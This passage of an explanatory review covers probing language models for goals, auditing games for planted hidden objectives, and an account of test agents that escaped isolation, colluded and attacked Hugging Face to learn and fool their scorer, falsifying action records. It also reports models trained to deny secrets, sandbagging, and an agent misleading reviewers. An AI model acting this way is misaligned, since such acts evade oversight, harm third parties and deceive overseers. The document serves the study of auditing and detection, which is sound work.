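The high scores for position are less impressive than they look, because several of the models receive measurements of the robot's own joints or hand as input. A probe may only be recovering a number the model was given. The held-back data also came from the same collections as the training data, so the scores don't show whether a probe works in unfamiliar situations.

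The researchers then used the probes to change behaviour. Whenever a probe's reading fell outside a chosen range, they made the smallest change to the activations that would bring it back into range. The table shows how often a real robot made the preferred choice in 50 attempts at each task.

| Preferred choice | Unmodified model | With a better prompt | With changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
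| Lift a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 100% |

These results show that the probes found a pattern connected to the model's choices, because changing the pattern changed what the robot did. If the probes had only picked up a coincidence in the data, the change would probably not have had this effect. But an imposed change can affect behaviour even if the unmodified model never uses the pattern in the same way.

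The study doesn't measure goals, and it would need a different definition of a feature to do so. In the study, a feature is an attribute of what the robot does, so if two models behave identically on the stated inputs, every feature that depends only on behaviour has the same value for both, even if their goals differ. The robot's choice between a banana and a fork is the closest the experiments come to a goal, and anyone watching could see that choice a moment later. Buurmeijer and colleagues list the need for labelled data as a limitation, and labels are hardest to obtain for goals that aren't visible in behaviour.

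### What probes add to the output

A probe can be accurate and still reveal nothing new, like the second sensor on the tracker's position. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) tested how often this happens for one property of language models, how badly they predict the next token of a text. The standard measure is the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

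A probe can predict the loss reasonably well from the activations. But anyone who can see the output probabilities can also partly predict the loss from the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its most likely token. A model with a confidence of 30% will usually have a higher loss than one with a confidence of 95%. Carmichael therefore measured how well the probe's readings matched the loss after controlling for confidence and the overall size of the activations.

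In the smallest GPT-2 model, the rank correlation between the probe's readings and the loss was 0.514, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the tokens. The adjustment reduced it to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, the adjustment removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, with a range from 43.8% to 75.8%. So for this property, more than half of the probe's apparent signal was usually available from the output.

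This comparison assumes the observer can see the output probabilities. Someone who reads only the text would learn more from the probe, because information about the model's confidence would also be new to them.

The values left after the adjustment varied widely. Carmichael treats any value up to 0.15 as too close to chance to count. The Pythia models in the table come from a research project that trained models of many sizes on the same text.

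| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 |

Size doesn't explain the pattern, since Pythia 1B kept the signal and falls between the two sizes of Pythia that lost it. Six Pythia designs kept a correlation of 0.21 to 0.38, while all three models with 24 layers and 16 heads, including a second version of the 1.4B model, ended up at about 0.10. Carmichael tried every layer and more flexible probes but couldn't recover the signal in the models that lacked it.

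The paper's title is slightly overstated. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and hidden units but very different results, so architecture alone can't determine the results. No other model in the Pythia project had either 24 layers or 16 heads, so nobody can say which of the two matters. Training can also weaken such readings while a model's predictions improve.

The practical gain was also small. Errors here are tokens with a loss above the median. When the probe and the confidence measure each flagged 10% of tokens in GPT-2, the errors that only the probe caught made up 10.8% of all errors, compared with 8.1% if the probe had flagged tokens at random. When each flagged 20%, the figures were 14.9% and 13.0%. On a set of false statements written to sound plausible, the probe did little better than guessing in three larger models.

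Carmichael doesn't measure goals either. The loss on a token shows how well a model predicted that piece of text, and researchers can calculate it exactly for every token, which gives them millions of correct labels. But the method raises the question of how much a probe adds to what behaviour already shows, which applies to any probe for goals. If a probe's results always match a model's behaviour in tests, testers can do without it. A probe is most valuable when it indicates a problem in a model that behaves well, but then behaviour can't confirm that the probe is right.

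### When some sensors are wrong

An observer who doesn't trust one sensor can add more and compare their readings. Control theorists have worked out how many are needed, mostly to protect power grids and other machinery against attackers who can falsify readings. The theory assumes a corrupted sensor could report anything, so it also covers sensors that are broken.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) showed in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that an observer can recover the state of a linear system when up to q sensors are corrupted, without knowing which, if and only if any two different states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, expressed this as a requirement that the state remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

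Having q spare sensors isn't enough. Suppose four sensors each read the tracker's stored target perfectly unless they are corrupted, and up to two may be. If they read 8, 8, 3 and 3, the target could be 8 or 3. If a fifth sensor also reads 8, the target can't be 3, because that would require three corrupted sensors. So the target can be recovered from five such sensors even if two are corrupted.

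The general proof works the same way. Suppose two states could each explain the readings if at most q sensors were wrong. Between the two explanations, at most 2q sensors are wrong. The remaining sensors are correct under both, so both states must fit their readings. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

Five sensors tolerate fewer corruptions when each reads only part of the state. Suppose a device stores two fixed numbers, a and g, and any two uncorrupted sensors are enough to work out both.

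| Sensor | What it reads | If a = 2 and g = 1 | If a = 2 and g = 3 | Actual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | a + g | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | a + 2g | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | a − g | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | a + 3g | 5 | 11 | 11 |

The observer can't tell whether g is 1 and sensors 4 and 5 are corrupted, or g is 3 and sensors 2 and 3 are corrupted. Removing four sensors leaves only one, which isn't enough to determine two numbers, so the condition fails for q = 2, though it holds for q = 1. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives an example with the same structure. Probes that each measure a different part of a goal would be in the same position as these sensors.

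No set of sensors can guarantee the right answer if half or more of them may be corrupted. Even with fewer, checking whether a system can tolerate q corrupted sensors can take a lot of work, because the observer may have to consider every set of 2q sensors. With 100 sensors and q = 10, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such sets. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) studies how hard it is to find the largest number of sensors that a system can lose and still be observable. The system can tolerate corruption in up to half that number.

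### Why probes may fail together

These results hold only if there is an upper limit on how many sensors are corrupted. In a factory, an engineer can justify this limit by putting the sensors on separate wires and buying them from different suppliers. Probes on a single network are much harder to separate.

Suppose each of five probes has a 10% chance of giving a wrong reading. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more are wrong is about 0.9%, so a majority vote is fairly safe. If all five fail for the same reason, the chance is 10%, no better than using one probe.

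Probes trained on the same layer are likely to share failures because they read the same activations. When Carmichael trained twenty probes on GPT-2 from different random starting points, they ranked tokens almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.993. This is good evidence that the training process is stable, but it also means that the twenty probes were effectively one sensor. Using different layers only partly solves this, because each layer calculates its activations from those of the layers before it. If an unfamiliar input changes how an early layer represents something, probes on all the later layers could be affected.

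Mistakes in the labels can cause shared failures too. Carmichael cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes distinguished deceptive from honest text very well, with AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999. But the probes sometimes reacted to deception as a topic rather than to an intention to deceive. If every deceptive example in the training data is also about deception, five probes trained on it could all learn to recognise the topic. All five would then wrongly classify an honest essay on fraud as deceptive.

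An observer who counted these probes as five separate sensors would expect to tolerate two failures, but one mistake in the training data could make all five wrong. Training the probes on examples collected in different ways should help, and so should comparing their results with evidence that doesn't depend on the labels, such as the effect of changing the activations. Observers can also test for shared errors with cases that separate the property from what usually accompanies it, such as honest conversations about deception and lies about the weather.

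## What have auditors found when they looked for hidden goals?

Auditors have often found hidden objectives that researchers planted in a model. Tools for inspecting the model's internals sometimes helped, but in the two most direct comparisons, methods that got the model to write something revealing worked best. Nobody knows how well either approach would work on a goal that arose in ordinary training.

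Most of the evidence comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or habit and a separate group of auditors tries to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the auditors' guesses.

### The first auditing game

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Reward models have biases, and one might, for example, score long answers too highly. According to *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, a summary from the United Nations University, the researchers trained the model on invented documents describing such biases. The model learned to exploit the biases, and further training taught it not to reveal this.

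Four teams then investigated the model, and three identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

The fourth team lacked both access to the model's internals and the training data, so the result can't separate the effects of the two. Its failure could also have been luck. If one team was going to fail whatever its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one.

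Some auditors used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable concept. According to UNU, auditors used these features to find the training documents about reward-model biases, even in cases where searching the documents by meaning had failed. In other cases, searching by meaning produced similar results without any activations.

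So the activations helped auditors find the right documents, which described the biases the model was exploiting. A developer that audits its own model also has the training data, but if a goal arose by accident, there may be no document that describes it.

Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents and report that these uncovered a model's hidden goal. The agents didn't do so reliably, and an unofficial summary with the same title gives a success rate of 13% for one version of the game.

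### AuditBench

In a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, are rarer. Many are habits rather than goals, though one model is described as secretly wanting users to become attached to it.

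The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then taught the models not to confess, again in two ways. One method trained them on answers from which another model had removed any confession. The other also penalised the original confessions. The researchers used all four combinations of training methods for each of 14 behaviours, which produced 56 models.

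The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

Three of the tools change how the model produces text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, it continues a piece of text outside any conversation. These tools helped a lot when another model generated a varied set of prompts and returned all the results, but none of them helped when the auditor had to think of the prompts itself.

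| Extra tool | Reads or changes internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The other inside tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows what word the model would choose if it stopped at a middle layer. How much the inside tools helped depended on how the researchers trained the model. The next table gives the average change for all five, compared with chat alone.

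| How the behaviour was planted | Confessions penalised? | Change with inside tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | No | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | No | Almost none |
| Documents | Yes | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Yes | −3.8 points |

The behavioural tools had a similar weakness. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. These models had learned the behaviour by predicting text about it, so asking them to continue a text may have brought out what they were trained on. On the models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their models best resembles a future model with a real hidden goal, so they advise testing tools on many kinds of model.

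### Why inside tools didn't always help

One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. For one of the models trained on documents, the auditor found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 attempts with sparse autoencoders, because these showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the auditor then asked about those subjects. With activation oracles, which describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with prefilling, and also in 15 with text completion with generated prompts.

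Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Tools that examine the model's internals did not help auditors find this behaviour. User sampling, in which the model writes a user's messages, exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another. It worked because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

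The difference may be because three of the inside tools read activations from 50 general questions. If none of those questions came from an Anthropic researcher, the behaviour may not have been active. Similarly, the sensor on the switched tracker reads zero while the switch is off.

In other cases, the tool found relevant evidence but the auditor couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. Sparse autoencoders found features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

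Steering towards honesty did worse. It often made models report faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time investigating them. A more capable auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might avoid some of these mistakes, so the results partly measure the auditor's skill.

### Finding a secret that the model denies

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues studied hidden knowledge instead of hidden goals. They trained one group of models to give hints about a secret word, another to follow a coded instruction, and a third to answer as if it knew the user's gender. All three groups denied having the secret when asked.

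A smaller language model acted as auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, which gave it much more information than a real auditor would have. When the secret was the user's gender, it had only two answers to choose from.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling let the auditor find the coded instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. In prefilling, the auditor starts the model's answer, for example with "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. Tools that look inside the model also did better than reading its answers alone, but by a smaller margin. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

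The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the secret may not appear in the activations at all. Tools that read the model's internals did better on ordinary questions that the model needed the secret to answer. As a check, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, before any secret had been planted. These gave the auditor little or no help, so the useful information came from the secret.

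An earlier draft of the study made inside tools look more effective than they were. The researchers had trained two groups of models on small sets of examples that were all about the secret, and this biased the models' activations towards it in general. After they added ten times as many unrelated examples, the inside tools became less effective at finding the secret word. Other auditing games could have the same problem, since they also plant behaviours with narrow training.

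Behavioural methods have also failed in some cases. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without inside access couldn't identify deliberately underperforming models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a planted loyalty that auditors without such access also missed.

### Turning activations into words

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can question them in plain language without building a new probe. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested them on four auditing tasks whose answers did not appear in the text. In AuditBench, oracles were one of the two best tools for examining a model's internals, and they beat chatting with the model alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

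An oracle's answer can be correct without revealing anything new. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. For example, if the activations come from a conversation in which the model praises a Russian policy, an oracle that recovers the words could guess that the model favours Russia. Anyone who read the conversation could make the same guess.

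Oracles can also miss what they were meant to find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on activations from models with a secret word could leave it unable to detect that particular concept. If an oracle reveals no hidden goal, an auditor therefore can't assume that the model has none.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses features shared by a group of reference models to explain as much of a target model's activations as possible, then looks for features in what remains. The researchers tested this on two models, each with three planted objectives, including promoting a fictional brand of dessert. They found features that were, on average, 5 to 22 times as active when the model pursued an objective as in ordinary answers. Suppressing the features removed the planted behaviour completely and didn't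 introduce it into the ordinary answers.

This is strong evidence that the features helped to cause the behaviour. But the researchers found the features using answers in which the model was already promoting the dessert. An auditor could have discovered the objective by reading those answers. The method may be more useful for explaining behaviour that auditors have already noticed than for finding it in the first place.

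### Audits before release

Developers use some of these methods on their own products. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals and other problems before releasing it in 2025. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either harmless model.

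The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. They conclude that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. This is little evidence about whether it would detect a model that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

The readings of models' internals in Anthropic's 2026 system cards support limited conclusions. Those for Claude Sonnet 5 concern whether it can recognise tests, not what its goals are. Another case involving interpretability comes from URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of a report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. An agent cheated on a task and widened a confidence interval so that its solution would "look plausible" to a human reviewer. This suggests that the agent intended to mislead on that task, but it could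 have done so without any lasting goal of deceiving people.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to infer the motives of AI agents without a planted answer to check against. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of their ability to break into software. To pass, an agent had to use a specified flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

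METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to get the answers to their tasks. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

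The agents' actions support this conclusion. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. If flags were all they wanted, they had little reason to attack Hugging Face three days later. They also set up scripts to report what the scoring program did, tried to swap in easier versions of the software they were supposed to attack, and developed ways to falsify the record of their actions.

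But their actions make sense only given what they believed. Their written reasoning showed that they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. In fact, as METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An observer who assumed that the agents knew this might have concluded that they didn't care about passing. As in the example of Alice's poker game, the same behaviour fits different goals depending on which beliefs the observer assumes.

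To count the motives, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could assign several motives to each agent. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or records for about 30%. These two motives can be hard to separate, because other agents' records might also reveal how the scorer worked.

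There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes in other parts of the analysis and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, though the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

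The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in changing the record of their reasoning. This makes the written reasoning more credible. They appeared to think that the scorer wouldn't read it, and if so, they had less reason to write it for show.

The agents' apparent concern for one another is harder to interpret. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing to get information for the rest, and several described this as altruistic. But many of those who volunteered believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag too early. Before agreeing to take part, one wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." An OpenAI researcher also said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have cared about the others, had little to lose, or done what they were trained to do.

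Someone could help test the main conclusion by putting new copies of the agents in the same situation and telling them that the scorer checks only the flag. If the original agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a stricter scorer, most of the copies should submit their flags and stop. METR couldn't run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

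The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Its conclusion is therefore limited to what the agents were trying to do during a few days in July. The evidence for that conclusion is fairly good, though it is a weaker claim than one about a goal stored in the model's weights.

### Are planted goals easier to find?

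A planted goal is probably easier to find, in some ways, than one that developed gradually over a long training process. The training used to plant a goal is usually narrow, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An investigator who compared the activations before and after this training could work out what it was about much better than one who only asked the model questions. A goal that developed gradually might be spread more widely through the network, and there might be no version of the model from just before the goal appeared to compare it with.

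In other ways, a planted goal may be harder to find than an accidental one. The researchers in these games trained their models to deny the objective under hostile questioning, which a developer wouldn't normally do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote about their plans at length. A model with an accidental goal might do the same, unless it had learned that admitting the goal lowered its scores.

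*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with natural ones. More games with planted behaviours won't settle this. Researchers would need cases where a model developed an objective by accident and they later identified it in another way, such as by retraining the model without the suspected cause.

The games also reveal little about false alarms. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, and the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In practice, an auditor has to decide whether a model has a hidden goal at all. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden goal, and an audit catches 58% of them but raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. The audit would flag about 6 models with a hidden goal and 99 without one.

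Nobody has measured the rate of false alarms well. Treutlein and colleagues had no false alarms, but they tested only two harmless models. An audit that wrongly flagged three-quarters of harmless models would still have about a 6% chance of clearing both.

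## Do readings from inside the system pick out a single goal?

Readings from inside a network usually don't pick out a single goal, because several explanations of what the network is doing tend to fit them equally well, even when researchers can record every activation without noise. There may also be no definite goal to find. In the auditing games, someone had deliberately given the model a goal, but when a model is supposed to have acquired one by accident, nobody can confirm that it exists. These problems are less serious for an auditor than they sound, because rival explanations often predict the same behaviour. When they don't, an experiment on the network can sometimes decide between them.

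### The case for an internal objective

Anything that selects actions needs a criterion for selecting them. Researchers who want to detect objectives inside neural networks call this criterion the internal objective. A thermostat's internal objective is the number that stands for the desired temperature, a chess program's is the function that scores positions, and the tracker's is the stored target.

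An internal objective should contain information about the outcome the system aims for, because otherwise it couldn't favour the actions that lead there. If the surroundings change, it should also contain information about the current situation, such as where the target is now. The part of the system that selects actions also has to use the objective. These properties narrow the search but don't identify a single objective. A mouse's memory of where the walls are also helps it choose a path to the cheese, but nobody would call that memory its objective.

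The first experiments used small networks that steer a mouse through a maze. One network had learned to reach a piece of cheese, another headed for the top right corner, and a third had random weights. Researchers trained probes to read the cheese's location from each layer. In the middle and later layers, where the researchers expected the network to choose its moves, the probes did best on the cheese-seeking network. They then added a red gem, which the cheese-seeking network had no reason to track. In the same layers, the probes could read the positions of the cheese and the mouse, but read the gem's position about as poorly as in the network with random weights.

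This is what the theory predicted, but it is weak evidence of an objective. The gem was harder to read than the cheese even from the original image. A layer also can't contain more information about the cheese than the image it was calculated from, so a probe's score shows how easily that kind of probe can extract the information, not how much the layer contains. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network. A network that had learned to avoid cheese would need to represent its location just as much as one that had learned to find it.

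### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar information in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model read a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The researchers trained a probe to predict what each square contained from the model's activations and the square's coordinates. The probe was right about 70% of the time. Its top prediction for the goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

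Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on this internal map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. Such moves might be attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map, so someone who watched only the model's moves could underestimate how goal-directed it was. Chance probably explains part of the 57.9%, because two of the four possible moves often lie on a shortest route. Overall, about 87% of moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the recovered map, so the probe's map may have been less accurate than whatever the model was using.

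The researchers couldn't establish that the model used the pattern their probes read. They replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. Replacing them at a single layer, in the tokens that the probes read, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations at every layer at once, either in the tokens that described the grid or in the token just before the move. Replacing every layer for the tokens that described the grid is close to showing the model a different grid.

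The goal in these experiments also came from the instructions. The model showed something closer to a goal from training when the researchers added a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key on 17% of trips, and 67% of the time when two routes were equally short and only one had a key on it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. One could call this a goal of collecting keys or a habit that distracts the model from its goal, and the experiments give no reason to prefer either description.

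### Doubts about measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with a behavioural measure by MacDermott and colleagues. A mouse scores highly on this measure if assuming it is trying to get cheese predicts its moves well. To calculate the score, an observer must first model the mouse as an agent with certain options and a rule for how much it values each outcome.

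Rajcic and Søgaard show how much depends on this model. If every path leads the mouse to the same place, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that wants to get there, and whether it counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer has set up the problem. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The observer must also make assumptions about how the mice reason about each other, and the calculation can become too large to carry out.

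It is also hard to decide how precisely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want the cheese now or be content to save it for later. An observer can rule out some of these goals by changing the maze, but can always think of another condition to add to the description.

Probes avoid some of these problems but introduce others. Two systems can pursue the same goal with very different internals, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. A system may also represent only part of its goal internally. For example, a mouse that reliably finds cheese might just be looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice's brains tracked how far the mice had progressed through a task. An animal that tracks its progress this way might not need a separate representation of the goal.

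As a demonstration, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to a second classifier. The classifier did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode their goals directly. But a network's weights determine everything it does, so running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that raw weights are hard to read.

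The yellow cheese is also less of a problem for an auditor than it seems. If the mouse is following the colour, it should run to a lemon, and "it wants something yellow" is then the more useful description because it predicts a mistake that "it wants cheese" doesn't predict.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing when they say that a score for goal-directedness measures how well a system fits the observer's model of an agent. Someone has to choose that model, just as someone has to decide which examples to label as having a goal when building a probe. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures altogether, but they want researchers to state the assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

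### The intentional stance

The philosophical background to this dispute is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. We can predict what a machine will do from its physical parts or from what it was designed to do. If it is too complicated for either, we can treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. On his view, we are justified in saying that a system has a goal when doing so helps to explain and predict what it does. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that two different descriptions of a system's goals could then be equally valid if both predict well.

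Other philosophers hold that a reason for acting is a cause of the action. On their view, an agent has a goal only if some state inside it helps cause its behaviour. Most attempts to read goals with probes assume something like this.

Two versions of the tracker show the difference. The original stores a target of 8. The second instead has a list that gives the next position for every position it could be in, and the entries happen to match the first tracker's moves. Both go to 8 wherever they start. On Dennett's view, it is equally reasonable to describe both trackers as heading for 8. On the causal view, only the first has a target, because the second has no state that stands for 8 and guides all its moves.

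An experimenter could tell the two trackers apart by editing what each one stores. Changing the first tracker's stored 8 to −8 makes it go to −8 wherever it starts, while changing one entry in the second tracker's list alters only one move. Developers would want to know which kind of system they have, because a goal stored in one place might be easy to correct, while one spread over thousands of separate habits would not.

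This suggests that, to support their view, people who believe in internal objectives need to find a part of the network that they can change to make the system pursue a different outcome, including in situations they didn't use to find that part. The experiments on mazes and grids haven't shown this. Repeated failures on systems that behave in a strongly goal-directed way would support Rajcic and Søgaard.

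Rajcic and Søgaard instead propose putting AI agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watching for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goals are. They concede that a simulation can go out of date as people find new uses for AI. Like other tests, it could also fail if the agents recognise that they are being tested.

An auditor can ask whether a model would resist being switched off in a particular situation without settling whether there is a single correct description of what the model wants. The question is about behaviour, so it can have an answer even if there is no such description. But the auditor still needs an explanation of the model that gives the right answer, and there may be a great many to choose from.

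### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. They first looked at a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

In the first of two searches, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that produce the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found that an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit fitted the activations. In total, they had more than 45,000 explanations of a network that computes one of the simplest functions in logic.

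In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for the first input without the second, or the second without the first. To test whether certain neurons carry out a step of an algorithm, researchers replace their activations with those from a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both passed. They found 159 ways of matching one or the other to the network.

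As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Choosing the simplest didn't help, because no single explanation stood out as simplest.

These networks may exaggerate the problem, since XOR has only four pairs of inputs and many descriptions can agree on four cases. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one function to four, but didn't clearly fall further after that. A goal that guides a language model in thousands of situations should be harder to describe in incompatible ways than XOR is. But a language model is also much larger than these networks, and in these experiments larger networks had more explanations.

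### Circuits in language models

Some of these explanations may not be rivals. Suppose a tracker keeps two copies of its target and can use either. One auditor finds the first copy, and another finds the second. They disagree about where the target is stored, but both know the tracker is going to 8. Their disagreement would matter if someone tried to remove the target by deleting one copy.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two largely separate circuits in GPT-2 that can each do the same task. In this standard task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", where the right answer is Bob. The researchers searched for one circuit and then for another that overlapped with it as little as possible. Each circuit got every answer right with the rest of the network's connections switched off. The first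 had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289, out of more than 30,000 in the network, and they shared only 96.

The researchers also tried removing one of the circuits and keeping everything else. Accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. So finding that a circuit works in isolation isn't enough to know what it does in the full network, where other connections may interfere with it.

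Circuits that look different can also be parts of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a word that appeared earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

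Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models that copied a word when given one cue and answered from memory when given another. The tests correctly detected both mechanisms. An auditor who finds two circuits that look different should therefore try each on the other's inputs before deciding that the model has two goals.

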